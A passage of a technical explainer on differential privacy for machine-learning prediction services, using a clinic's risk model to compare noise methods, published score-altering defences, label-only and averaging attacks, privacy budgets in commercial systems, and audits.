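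The fixed threshold is essential. If the service always picked the 100 nearest people, adding one person to the data could push someone else out of the group. Whether a person took part would then depend on other people's records, and every query would have to count against everyone's privacy budget.

On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the method answered 2,000 queries at 96% accuracy within a guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$. The median person in the training data had used about 1.2 of that. Each vote uses more of the privacy budget for people who have few others like them in the data. The guarantee compares the data with and without a person, so its epsilon doubles when applied to a hidden attribute.

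Most of the accuracy came from a public image model trained on 14 million pictures to place similar photographs close together. With an older public model, at $\varepsilon=0.5$, accuracy on 1,000 queries fell from 95% to 79%. A clinic may have no public model for measuring how similar patients are, and would then have to build its own measure without using its patients' data.

### What the service can return

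The methods differ in which kind of confidence remains clear after the noise is added. The table gives the noise for one answer at $\varepsilon=1$ in the clinic's examples.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Noise scale | What the service can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised linear model | logit | 0.02 | a probability |
| Regularised linear model | probability | 0.005 | a probability, clipped to stay between 0 and 1 |
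| 100 separate models | average of their scores | 0.01 | an average probability |
| 100 separate models | vote count | 1 vote | a label, or the share of models that chose it |
| One network, smooth sensitivity ($\delta=10^{-5}$) | label coded 0 or 1 | 0.26 if safe against 50 changes, 2 at the cut-off | a label |
| Nearest neighbours | neighbour count and weighted votes | grows with the number of neighbours | a label and a noisy count of neighbours |

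For a linear model, it is better to add the noise to the logit than to the probability. The two choices have the same effect at a risk of 50% but differ for rare outcomes. If a patient's true risk is 1%, noise of scale 0.005 on the probability typically changes that figure by half, and about 7% of the time it pushes the result below zero. Noise of scale 0.02 on the logit gives the same guarantee but changes the odds by about 2%, so the reported risk will usually lie between 0.94% and 1.06%. A change in the logit moves probabilities near 0 or 1 much less than those near 50%, so the effect of the noise shrinks along with the patient's influence, and the clinic doesn't have to adjust anything.

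The same trick helps with separate models. The clinic could limit each model's logit to between −5 and 5 before averaging, so that one patient could move the average by at most $10/100=0.1$. With noise of that scale, a 1% risk would usually come out between 0.7% and 1.4%. Noise of scale 0.01 on the average probability would typically be about as large as the risk itself.

The nearest-neighbour method computes the label from the noisy vote totals, so the service could also publish those totals with no further privacy loss. If 200 similar patients voted and 60 of them had returned to hospital, the ratio of the noisy totals would give a rough estimate of the risk of return.

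A vote among models measures how far the models agree, not the patient's risk, however little noise it contains. If all 100 of the clinic's models estimate a patient's risk of returning at 30%, all 100 vote "will not return" and the count for "yes" is zero. A clinic that used the counts to decide whom to phone would give that patient the same priority as one whose risk was 2%.

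## Altering scores without a privacy guarantee

Noisy logits, noisy votes and smooth sensitivity all start from a limit on how much one training record can change an answer. Many published defences use no such limit and instead change the scores to make particular attacks fail. Their designers judge them by how often those attacks still succeed. Nearly all the tests use membership inference, but the results also matter for the clinic's hidden attribute, because an attacker can turn a membership test into an attribute attack.

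### Fewer digits, fewer classes, no scores

A service can round its scores, return only the few most probable classes, or return only the hard label. Shokri and colleagues tried all of these against their own membership attack, and the attack still worked. Returning only the top class and its score would hide nothing at the clinic, because the model has two outcomes and one score determines the other.

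Rounding to two decimal places hides the difference between the two candidate models that scored one case 0.2500 and 0.2507. But an attacker with the other 9,999 records can train both candidates and search for a case that they score 0.2547 and 0.2554. The clinic then returns either 0.25 or 0.26, which shows which candidate it deployed. Hard labels fail in the same way for a case that the candidates score 0.4997 and 0.5004. Both methods are deterministic, so neither has a finite epsilon.

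### Changes designed to mislead an attacker

In many membership attacks, the attacker trains a classifier to predict from a list of scores whether a record was in the training data. Small, well-chosen changes to a classifier's input can mislead it, and *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this to defend against such attacks. The service trains its own version of the attacker's classifier. For each query, it looks for the smallest change to the scores that brings this classifier's estimated probability of membership to 50% while keeping the same top label. It then makes the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.

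Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that a record was in the training data, lowering that estimate to 50% requires changes to the scores that add up to 0.8, and the budget is 0.4. The service makes the changes half the time, so the classifier's estimate averages 70%. Jia and colleagues call the budget epsilon, but it measures distortion and is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy. The service makes the random choice once per query, so repeating a query returns the same scores. In Jia and colleagues' tests on three datasets, every attack became less accurate as the budget grew.

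*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead makes everyone's scores look like those of people outside the training data. It trains a small network to reproduce the target model's scores for such people, then passes all of the model's scores through that network. Predicted labels can also reveal who was in the training data, because the model labels those people correctly more often. *Purifier* therefore returns the second most probable label for enough training records to lower accuracy on the training data to the level on new data.

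Yang and colleagues compared several defences on shopping records that a model sorted into 100 types of customer. Random guessing would be 50% accurate in both attack columns.

| Defence | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack using scores and labels | Attack using only whether the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 70.4% | 57.8% |
| MemGuard | 84.4% | 62.3% | 57.8% |
| Random noise | 84.4% | 60.1% | 57.8% |
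| Hard labels only | 84.4% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Purifier | 83.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

Purifier did best because it was the only one of these defences to change any labels. However, it marked about one training record in six for a deliberate label change, so a patient whose record trained the clinic's model could come back for a score and get the wrong answer. The service also has to recognise those records when somebody submits them, and on a set of face photographs it did so reliably only if no input value had changed by more than one part in ten billion. An attacker might therefore alter a record slightly, see the label switch back, and conclude that the record was in the training data. On the same photographs, an attack that measures how easily a label changes ranked a training record above an outside one 77% of the time without Purifier and 62% with it.

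Yang and colleagues also tested attribute inference, which few of these studies do. An attacker who saw the scores of a model that judged gender from photographs could name the person's race, out of five categories, 31.1% of the time. Purifier reduced this to 20.9%, about as good as random guessing. The attacker infers the race of the person in the queried photograph and sees one answer per photograph. Yang and colleagues exclude attacks that compare answers to different versions of a record, which is the method the outsider at the clinic uses.

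*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) presents DynaNoise, a method that adds Gaussian noise to a model's logits, with a variance that rises with the model's confidence. It measures confidence on a scale from 0 (all classes equally probable) to 1 (certainty). After adding the noise, it divides the logits by a constant, which pulls the scores closer together. At the clinic, a patient with a 25% risk would rate 0.19 on this scale and a patient with a 1% risk 0.92, so the second patient's logit would get more noise. Yet one training record can change either patient's logit by at most 0.02. Confidence is a rough sign of memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much one record can change a logit.

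On a set of small photographs in ten categories, six attacks were right 61% to 64% of the time without a defence and 50% to 53% with DynaNoise, while the model's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. DynaNoise helped less on larger photographs, where the accuracy of the strongest type of attack, which compares the model with copies that the attacker trains, fell only from 57.2% to 56.0%. The attacker in these tests trained those copies without the defence, so an attacker who allowed for it might do better. Forough and Haddadi say that the method has no formal guarantee, is vulnerable to repeated queries and does not address attacks that use only labels.

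### An epsilon for lists of scores

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, do use a mechanism from differential privacy, and they apply it to the scores of a model that is already running. In their example, a model returns scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The method splits the range from 0 to 1 halfway between the scores and puts five evenly spaced candidates in each half, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.9. It replaces each score with a random candidate from the same half, favouring those close to the original. The published scores $z_i$ then depend only on the replacements $y'_i$:

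$$z_i=\frac{e^{\varepsilon y'_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon y'_j/2}} .$$

The scores stay in the same order, so the label never changes.

Differential privacy for people in the training data compares two training sets. Ye and colleagues' proof instead compares two lists of scores, and they state that the protection covers the scores "rather than the original training dataset". A guarantee that made every possible list of scores hard to distinguish from every other would also protect people in the training data, because changing one training record can only change one list into another. Ye and colleagues' guarantee covers far fewer pairs, because the proof sorts each list by size and requires the sum of any two adjacent scores to be the same in both lists. If the first score is higher by $d$ in one list, the second must be lower by $d$, the third higher by $d$, and so on. Both lists add up to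 1, so with an odd number of classes $d$ must be zero, and the guarantee compares each list only with itself.

With two classes the condition always holds, but sorting the scores discards which class each one belongs to. Scores of 0.4997 and 0.5004 for "will return" look almost identical once sorted, but they produce different labels, and the method publishes the label unchanged. If one patient's training record moves the score from one to the other, an attacker sees the label change every time. So this epsilon doesn't limit what the output can reveal about people in the training data.

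The proof has another gap. The method weights each candidate by one over its distance from the original score. The mechanism needs a finite limit on how much this weight can vary, but no such limit exists. In Ye and colleagues' example, the original score of 0.2 is also one of the candidates, so the distance is zero.

They recognise that somebody could recover the original scores by asking about the same record many times, so they derive a maximum number of queries per record. By their count, one answer uses $\varepsilon$ for each class, so an answer with ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$ uses 1. Their formula nevertheless allows seven queries within a total of 2, because it limits the average privacy loss. Differential privacy is defined by the worst case, in which seven answers could use 7. A limit per queried record also doesn't protect the people in the training data, because an outsider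 can submit thousands of different cases and the same patient's training record influences all the answers.

The method is effective at flattening the scores. At $\varepsilon=1$, every patient at the clinic with a risk below 50% would get a published risk between 39% and 49%, whether the true figure was 1% or 45%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average distortion was 0.948, almost exactly the distance between complete certainty and an even split among ten classes.

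Flattening the scores defeats attacks that rely on high confidence. On small photographs, one such attack fell from 65.6% accuracy to 50.1%, compared with 53.9% under MemGuard. Its accuracy was still only 52.3% at $\varepsilon=2$. For ten classes, the formal guarantee at that setting would allow an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 485 million, so the guarantee cannot explain the result. But the model labelled 99.1% of its training photographs and 81.6% of new ones correctly, and the defence changed neither figure. An attacker who guessed that a photograph was in the training set whenever the model labelled it correctly would still have been right 58.8% of the time. Ye and colleagues leave label-only attacks to later work.

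### Membership from labels alone

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) shows how much more an attacker can learn from labels. In a logistic regression, a case's logit is proportional to its distance from the boundary where the label changes. An attacker can submit altered copies of a record to find how far it must move before the label flips, and so rank cases exactly as the scores would. Neural networks behave similarly close to the data, and the label of a training record tends to withstand larger changes than the label of a new one. A simple version of the attack randomly alters a record many times and counts how often the label stays the same.

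Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this against the strongest possible MemGuard, which may change the scores in any way that keeps the label. The figures show the attacks' accuracy, and guessing is again right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Whether the label is right | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
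| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" calls defences of this kind confidence masking. An attacker can guess who was in the training data just by checking whether the model's predicted label is right. If a defence pushes a score attack below the accuracy of that check, it has misled the attack without removing the leak. The paper predicts that rounding, truncation and an earlier version of Purifier, which kept every label, will fail for the same reason. However, most of the models it tested overfitted heavily. On the census records, where the model overfitted least, the label-only attack did no better than the simple check.

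Their label-only attack on these datasets used 10,000 queries per record. A version for images matched the score attack with about 2,500, costing around 25 cents per image. Later attacks need far fewer queries. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes one that needs 10 to 50 and another, OSLO, that needs a single hard label. *Res-MIA* (2026) points out that such attacks often depend on building meaningful variations of the input. For a patient's record, this is easy to do by changing a few numbers.

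In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, the only defences that consistently worked were differentially private training and strong regularisation with the kind of penalty the clinic uses. Both limit how closely a model can fit one record. Only these two protected unusual records, which were otherwise easier to attack. On 2,500 photographs, both greatly reduced accuracy, and private training matched an unprotected model's accuracy only at an epsilon above 100, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Starting from a model trained on other images recovered most of the lost accuracy.

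### The most exposed records

An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out that a procedure that exposes only one person would pass the usual evaluations if the test included enough people.

They then trained 20,000 models on random halves of a set of 50,000 photographs to measure the risk to each photograph. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training photographs overall, but the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs tended to have wrong labels or odd content, such as a boat on land. A patient with a rare combination of conditions might be similarly exposed by a clinic's model.

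Aerni and colleagues retested five defences with attacks adapted to each one and aimed at the most exposed records. They found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation showed, and none of the five protected those records effectively. One of them, HAMP, replaces the scores with random ones in the same order, which Aerni and colleagues call an obvious case of confidence masking. Forough and Haddadi's attacks on HAMP had been right almost exactly 50% of the time. Private training did better than all five defences at similar accuracy, although its noise was too small to give a meaningful guarantee.

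### When a cheap defence may be enough

That last result also supports people who favour defences without proofs, since the best protection in the test came without a useful guarantee. Altering scores has practical advantages as well. A service may have bought its model, or may no longer hold the data to retrain it. DynaNoise needs one draw of noise per answer and leaves the label alone most of the time, and Ye and colleagues' method always keeps it. (Not every such defence is cheap. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Purifier took 18 times as long as the model itself to answer a query, and MemGuard more than 7,000 times.)

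Many attackers are also weaker than those in the best evaluations. The strong attack that Aerni and colleagues adapted relies on the attacker training dozens of models on similar data. With only two, it does little better than guessing, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026). Someone who is just curious about a neighbour is unlikely to train dozens of models, and changing the scores may be enough to stop them. But the service can't control who sends the queries, and a change that stops current attacks may not stop future ones.

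## What happens to the guarantee when queries repeat

Laplace noise of scale 0.02 on the logit makes one answer from the clinic's model private at $\varepsilon=1$, because no patient's record can move a logit by more than 0.02. An outsider who repeats the same query gets a new draw of the noise each time, and can average the answers to remove almost all of it.

### Averaging

Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging $n$ answers reduces the standard deviation of the error by a factor of $\sqrt n$. For one noisy logit from the clinic, the standard deviation is 0.028. Averaging 100 reduces it to 0.0028, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.00028.

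Consider again the attacker who has the other 9,999 records and has trained both candidate models, one with past treatment and one without. The models score a certain case 0.2500 and 0.2507, a gap of 0.0037 on the logit. If the attacker starts at even odds, one noisy answer lets them name the right model 54% of the time. Averaging 100 answers raises this to about 75%, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 98%. Each answer still satisfies the definition by itself, but the simplest accounting gives the 1,000 answers together an epsilon of 1,000. (Taking the median would work even better, since for Laplace noise its error is about 30% smaller than that of the average.)

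Repeating queries is a poor way to copy a whole model. *CREDIT* (2026), which deals with model theft, points out that each repeat uses up a query that could have covered a new case. Attribute inference needs only one or two accurate scores, so this drawback does little to protect the clinic's patients.

### Noise with hard limits

A service might prefer noise that never moves a score by more than a fixed amount, so that no answer is absurdly wrong, but repeated queries undo such noise even more easily. Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly how fast in *PRIVEE*. In their setting, several organisations hold different facts about the same people and compute a joint score without pooling their data, and one organisation tries to infer the others' facts from the score. The people at risk are therefore those being scored, not those in the training data, and the paper does not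 claim differential privacy for its method.

PRIVEE multiplies each score by a random factor from a known range, then subtracts a known constant. The range depends on the score's rank, so the order of the scores never changes. In a two-outcome example, a score of 0.20 gets a factor between 1 and 1.5. Suppose three queries happen to draw 1.4, 1.1 and 1.3. Once the attacker has added the constant back, the results are 0.28, 0.22 and 0.26. The attacker knows that the factor cannot fall below 1, so the smallest result, 0.22, is the best estimate, and it can only improve with more queries. After $T$ queries, the probability that the error is below $t$ is

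$$1-(1-\kappa t)^{T},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the score and the width of the range, and is 10 here. The expected error is $0.1/(T+1)$. After 1,000 queries it is 0.0001, whereas averaging would leave about 0.0007, because an average improves only with the square root of $T$. In simulations of up to 1,000 repeats, the error closely followed the formula.

Madabushi and colleagues recommend limiting repeats and use the formula to set the limit. To keep the attacker below a 50% chance of getting within 0.01 of the true score, the service could answer this question at most six times.

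Bounded noise is weak because its range has edges. If one training record shifts a score slightly, the edges shift with it, and some outputs become possible with the record and impossible without it. This rules out differential privacy with any finite epsilon when delta is zero. Laplace and Gaussian noise have no edges, so the smallest of many answers doesn't approach a lower limit that would reveal the score.

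### Stored answers

The obvious remedy is to draw the noise only once for each case. The clinic can store each noisy score and return it whenever the same case comes in, or compute the noise from the case and a secret key so that it is the same every time. Returning a stored answer is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss, and an attacker who repeats a query 1,000 times gets the same score each time.

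The attacker can respond by changing the case slightly. The clinic's regulariser caps the length of $\theta$ at about 11.8, so a change of length 0.00001 moves the case's logit by at most 0.00012, about a thirtieth of the gap the attacker is looking for. If the clinic recognises only exact repeats, each of 1,000 such variants gets fresh noise, and averaging works as before.

Rounding a case's details before looking it up would stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over close variants, since they would all share one stored answer. But in a linear model, the logit of a case halfway between two others is the average of their logits. The attacker can therefore choose 500 pairs of very different cases, each pair centred on the target, and average all 1,000 answers to estimate the target's logit. Rounding doesn't prevent this because no query looks like a repeat of another.

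Database systems have the same problem. The number of patients can be found by adding the counts of women and men, or the counts of patients under 50 and patients 50 or over, and each sum gives a new noisy estimate of the same total. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) combines such estimates to remove the noise, and concludes that the safe course is to increase the noise with the number of queries. Simply rewording a query can also produce new noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) gives the example of the conditions age = 50, age + 1 = 51 and age + 2 = 52, which select the same people but get different noise if the system derives it from the text of the query.

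Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases, was designed to allow unlimited queries by making its noise "sticky". Part of the noise on each count depends on the wording of each condition, and part depends on exactly which people match. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked the original version. They cancelled part of the noise by comparing queries, obtained fresh draws by adding conditions that didn't change who matched, and exploited the noise's dependence on who was in the group. On four real datasets they inferred a private yes/no attribute with 93% to 97% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. An optimised attack reached 92% with at most 32 queries, though it covered only 55% of the people. They attacked counts rather than model scores, but a clinic that relied on stored noise alone would run a similar risk.

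Someone with several accounts can learn more if the clinic stores answers separately for each, because ten accounts can then get ten answers to the same question, each with independent noise. A shared store prevents that, but ten accounts can still ask ten times as many new questions if each has its own allowance. A guarantee that covers all of these cases has to limit how much all the answers reveal in total, whoever asks and however they phrase the questions.

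### How privacy losses add up

Under basic composition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, and so do the deltas. This bound holds for any mixture of methods, and a tighter one is hard to find when there are only a few answers.

For many answers it is too pessimistic. It assumes that every answer points as strongly as possible towards the same dataset. In fact the noise sometimes makes the true dataset look less likely, so the evidence wanders back and forth as it accumulates. Advanced composition takes advantage of this in exchange for a small delta. In the version that van der Maaten and Hannun use, $k$ answers with an epsilon of $\varepsilon_0$ each have a total of at most

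$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+\frac{k\varepsilon_0^2}{2}.$$

The square-root term comes from the wandering, and the last term from the slight average drift towards the truth. For 100 answers at $\varepsilon_0=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, basic composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, and this formula gives 5.3.

Rényi differential privacy keeps a finer record of each answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the answer under two neighbouring datasets, it bounds

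$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

for a range of values of $\alpha$ above 1. Larger values give more weight to the rare outputs that reveal most. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and sensitivity $\Delta$, the bound is $\alpha\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Over many answers, the service simply adds the bounds for each $\alpha$. At the end it converts the total back into an epsilon, in the simplest way by adding $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ and choosing the $\alpha$ that gives the smallest result.

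If all the noise is Gaussian, the service can avoid the conversion. Gaussian differential privacy describes an answer by the ratio $r=\Delta/\sigma$, and $k$ answers with ratio $r$ together reveal, in the worst case, exactly as much as one answer with ratio $r\sqrt k$. Balle and Wang's exact condition for a single answer then gives epsilon for the whole series.

### A thousand answers from the clinic

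Suppose the clinic promises a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 for 1,000 answers. Basic composition leaves 0.001 for each answer, which requires Laplace noise of scale 20 on the logit. A patient with a 73% risk has a logit of 1, so with this much noise the reported risk would fall on the correct side of 50% only 52% of the time.

With $\delta=10^{-5}$, advanced composition allows an epsilon of 0.0065 per answer, which lowers the Laplace scale to 3.1. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.1 under Rényi accounting with the simple conversion, but only about 2.4 under the exact Gaussian condition. With a standard deviation of 3.1, noise one standard deviation below or above zero changes the 73% risk to 11% or 98%. With 2.4, it changes the risk to 20% or 97%, and the noisy score still falls on the wrong side of 50% about a third of the time.

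The table shows how the noise grows with the number of answers at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. The last column uses Gaussian noise.

| Answers promised | Laplace noise, basic composition (standard deviation) | Gaussian noise, exact condition, $\delta=10^{-5}$ (standard deviation) | A 73% risk, one standard deviation down or up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 72% or 75% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 68% or 77% |
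| 100 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 56% or 85% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.4 | 20% or 97% |
| 10,000 | 280 | 7.5 | 0.2% or 99.98% |

Laplace noise with basic composition is better for up to six answers, and Gaussian noise is better beyond that.

An attacker can still average repeated answers. If the clinic draws fresh noise each time and the attacker uses all 1,000 answers on one case, the average has an error of $2.4/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.075$ (or 0.1 if the clinic used 3.1). The clinic would have added exactly this much Gaussian noise to a single answer at $\varepsilon=1$, so the attacker gains nothing beyond what the guarantee allows. An attacker who started at even odds on a patient's hidden attribute could be right at most 55% of the time. When trying to tell apart the two candidate models that score a case 0.2500 and 0.2507, the attacker would be right 51% of the time, compared with 98% when the clinic ignored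 repetition.

Someone who asks about the same case 1,000 times ends up with an accurate score, while a doctor who asks once gets a nearly useless one. Storing the first noisy score and returning it for every repeat query removes the attacker's advantage. The attacker then has to find 1,000 different cases to get the same information, and a doctor's second request for the same patient reveals nothing new.

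### Questions chosen after earlier answers

An outsider can read each reply before choosing the next query. One who does not know the model might use the early replies to find the kinds of case where treatment matters most, then use the remaining queries on those. All the composition rules above allow for such adaptive queries, provided the clinic fixes its noise in advance. Some tighter rules hold only for queries fixed beforehand, and LinkedIn's engineers had to reject one for their analytics system for that reason.

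The clinic might also want to vary the noise between queries, for example by giving an urgent case a more accurate score. The privacy loss of later answers then depends on earlier ones, so the service needs a rule called a privacy filter. Before each answer, the filter checks whether the total privacy loss would exceed the promised limit, and blocks the answer if it would.

Zhu and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method applies a separate filter to each person, which stops the method from using their record before it can exceed its privacy allowance. If each person's accumulated Rényi loss stays below a common limit, whatever the answers turn out to be, the whole series of answers satisfies the guarantee at that limit. An older nearest-neighbour method, which counted every query against everyone's allowance, needed a total epsilon of 4.1 to match the accuracy that theirs reached at 2.0.

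Under per-person accounting, a vote in a small group uses more of a patient's allowance, so if outsiders ask about unusual patients, the records needed to answer those questions are retired first. An outsider could exhaust a group of records on purpose by repeatedly asking about the same kind of patient. The clinic also cannot publish how much allowance each person has left, because that depends on the private records. Per-person accounting does not help the clinic's logistic regression, since every patient's record influences $\theta$ and therefore every score.

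### When the budget runs out

A clinic that scores 50 new cases a day for outsiders would use up 1,000 answers in 20 working days. After that, it can keep returning stored answers and compute anything from them. Zhu and colleagues answered another 1,000 queries by reusing earlier predictions, with no additional privacy loss. If stored answers aren't enough, the clinic has to stop answering or collect new data.

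Often the service does not know how many questions will come. It could use half of its remaining privacy budget on each answer and never quite run out, but by the tenth answer the Laplace noise would have a scale of about 20, as large as if it had promised 1,000 equal answers. *LAPRAS* (Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting the questions. The method answers the predicted ones together in advance, which needs less noise when they overlap, and stores the results. It answers unexpected questions from a separate share of the budget, estimating from the first arrivals how many more to expect. On counts from a census table at $\varepsilon=1$, the typical error was 14 when the predictions were good, compared with 193 for independent noise. When the predictions were almost all wrong, the error was 202, compared with 187 for independent noise. The method assumes that questions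 arrive in random order, but an attacker may not send them that way. A wrong forecast makes the answers less accurate but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

If all users share one privacy budget, a single user can use it up within hours, leaving no answers for the others. Giving each user a separate budget prevents this, but the guarantee then holds only if users do not pool what they learn.

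Resetting the budget on a schedule is safe only if the data change too. If the clinic renewed its total $\varepsilon$ of 1 every month on the same 10,000 patients, the cumulative $\varepsilon$ after a year would be about 4 by Gaussian accounting and 12 by basic composition. At $\varepsilon=4$, one person's answers can multiply an attacker's odds by 55, ignoring the small allowance for delta.

### Budgets in real services

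The most fully documented budget system is LinkedIn's, which lets marketers ask which articles or topics particular groups of members engage with. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam et al., 2020) describes the system before its general release, when only trusted partners could use it. The system checks the analyst's remaining budget before each query and deducts the amount used afterwards. Each month, an analyst could use 3,000 units of information and make 30 calls of the kind that could reveal a previously unlisted item. Most lists of results used two units per item. Once either limit was reached, the analyst could repeat old questions or wait for the next month.

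LinkedIn first ran the accounting without enforcing it, to see how partners behaved. The chosen limit on information would have affected fewer than 7% of analysts, and the limit on calls fewer than 5%. The system also generates its noise from a secret key, the query and the date, so everybody who asks the same question on the same day gets the same answer. The engineers considered an analyst who repeats one question for 30 days while the data stay the same, and set the noise so that the average of the answers would reveal the true count about 11% of the time.

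The resulting guarantee is weak, with a monthly epsilon of 34.9 under the tighter rule and 450 under basic composition. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee stops being very meaningful once epsilon passes about 1, and they justify their settings by the particular attacks they considered. They also assume that analysts do not collude. The monthly reset is partly justified because the system keeps data for only 30 days, but somebody who reads the same kind of article every month contributes much the same information again.

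Commercial database services have similar controls. Snowflake adds up the privacy loss from analysts' queries and, by default, resets the total to zero every week. AWS Clean Rooms, which lets companies analyse each other's data, shows customers an estimate of how many private queries they have left. AWS warns in its documentation that refreshing this allowance monthly can reveal "arbitrary amounts of information" about rows that are queried repeatedly. In October 2025 AWS added a control that comes closer to the clinic's situation. It sets daily, weekly, monthly or lifetime caps on how often a company's data can be used to train or run a custom machine-learning model. But it counts uses rather than privacy loss, adds no noise, and applies to private collaborations.

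No public classifier service appears to document a differential privacy budget for its scores, though public records of such systems are still sparse. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a research prototype that listed 21 differential privacy deployments of all kinds. Many online services limit how many requests a customer can make, but a rate limit without noise provides no epsilon.

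### What audits find

An accounted epsilon is an upper limit on leakage. An audit estimates a lower limit by attacking the system and measuring how well the attack does. In *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues carried out the first such audits of services that add noise to their answers. They tested the voting method PATE and CaPC, a version of PATE for several organisations. They also tested PromptPATE, in which each voter is a language model shown a single private example, and an older nearest-neighbour method.

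For each system, the researchers built two datasets that differed in one record, either an ordinary one or one planted to cause as much change as possible. The attacker either asked natural questions from test data or repeated one well-chosen question, then tried to tell from the labels which dataset the service was using. Each answer reveals so little that a useful measurement took about 100 million trials per question. The researchers could not retrain the models that many times, so for PATE and CaPC they used a limited number of training runs to estimate how the votes vary and simulated the rest.

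In the three voting systems, the standard accounting gave a higher privacy loss than an exact calculation from the vote counts, even though it assigns a lower loss to answers on which most models agree. The nearest-neighbour method had a larger gap between the calculated privacy loss and the loss measured by attack, because its accounting assumes the worst case for every question.

In tests by Chadha and colleagues, attackers who repeated a question learned far more than those limited to natural questions. Most natural questions are easy, so the voting models agree and one record hardly matters. It is also difficult to plant one record that changes the votes on many different questions. With natural questions, the measured leakage was negligible for PATE but substantial for PromptPATE, where a single planted example can control one voting model's answer to every question. Chadha and colleagues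 note that storing answers would limit the damage from repetition, the only kind of chosen questioning they tested.

The audits do not show that the clinic could safely use less noise. Gaussian accounting for its linear model does not overstate the privacy loss if an attacker finds a case where one record moves the logit by the full 0.02. Chadha and colleagues also warn that people might use the paper's results to justify settings that stop these attacks but not stronger ones.

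## Whether a model can answer privately without limit

The clinic can answer any number of questions within a fixed epsilon if it adds noise to its model once and then uses only the noisy model. One patient's record changes the parameters $\theta$ by at most 0.02, so the clinic can add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, delete the exact values and compute all later scores from the noisy ones. Computing those scores is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. Van der Maaten and Hannun call this the model sensitivity method.

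### Noise added once

At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.1 by the textbook formula and 0.075 by Balle and Wang's exact condition. A case's logit is $\theta^{\top}x$, so the noise in the logit also has a standard deviation of 0.075 when $x$ has length 1, and less when $x$ is shorter. With a standard deviation of 0.075, a 73% risk would usually come out between 70% and 76%.

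Adding separate noise to each of 1,000 answers requires a standard deviation of 2.4 under the exact condition, or 3.1 under simpler accounting. Per-answer accounting requires this much noise because it counts every answer as new evidence about the patient, although all the answers come from the same $\theta$. If the noise is added to the parameters instead, an attacker who combines answers can recover only the noisy $\theta$. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore guess correctly at most 55% of the time, however many queries they make.

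Gaussian noise works equally well on the parameters or the answers for one answer, and is better on the parameters for two or more. Laplace noise on the answers is better than Gaussian noise on the parameters for one or two answers, and worse for three or more. If the clinic requires $\delta=0$, the parameter noise has to grow with the number of inputs. For 50 inputs, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 to the logit, and Laplace noise on each answer is then better for up to five answers.

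An outsider can still solve for the parameters from the scores, as *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) points out for linear regression, but they now get only the noisy parameters, which the guarantee already covers. The clinic also no longer has to shorten over-long cases to protect its patients, although the scores for those cases will be noisier.

The drawback of adding noise to the model's parameters is that the error never changes. Suppose the clinic phones everyone whose risk is above 25%, and a patient's exact score would be 24.5%. The noise has a 36% chance of putting that patient above 25%, and if it does, every later query will give the same wrong result. Stored noisy answers also repeat their errors, but those errors are independent from one patient to the next. An error in the parameter for diabetes affects every diabetic patient in the same direction for as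 long as the clinic uses the model. The clinic cannot fix this by testing several draws of noise on its patients' records and keeping the most accurate, because that choice would use the data again.

The guarantee also covers only one trained model. A clinic that retrains every month on mostly the same patients releases twelve models a year, and to keep the year's total privacy loss at $\varepsilon=1$ it would need noise of about 0.26 on each parameter.

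### Why answering for ever can be as hard as publishing

One patient's influence on the clinic's model has a small limit because the model is linear and regularised. For other kinds of model, training privately can take far more data than training normally, which is why Dwork and Feldman proposed private prediction.

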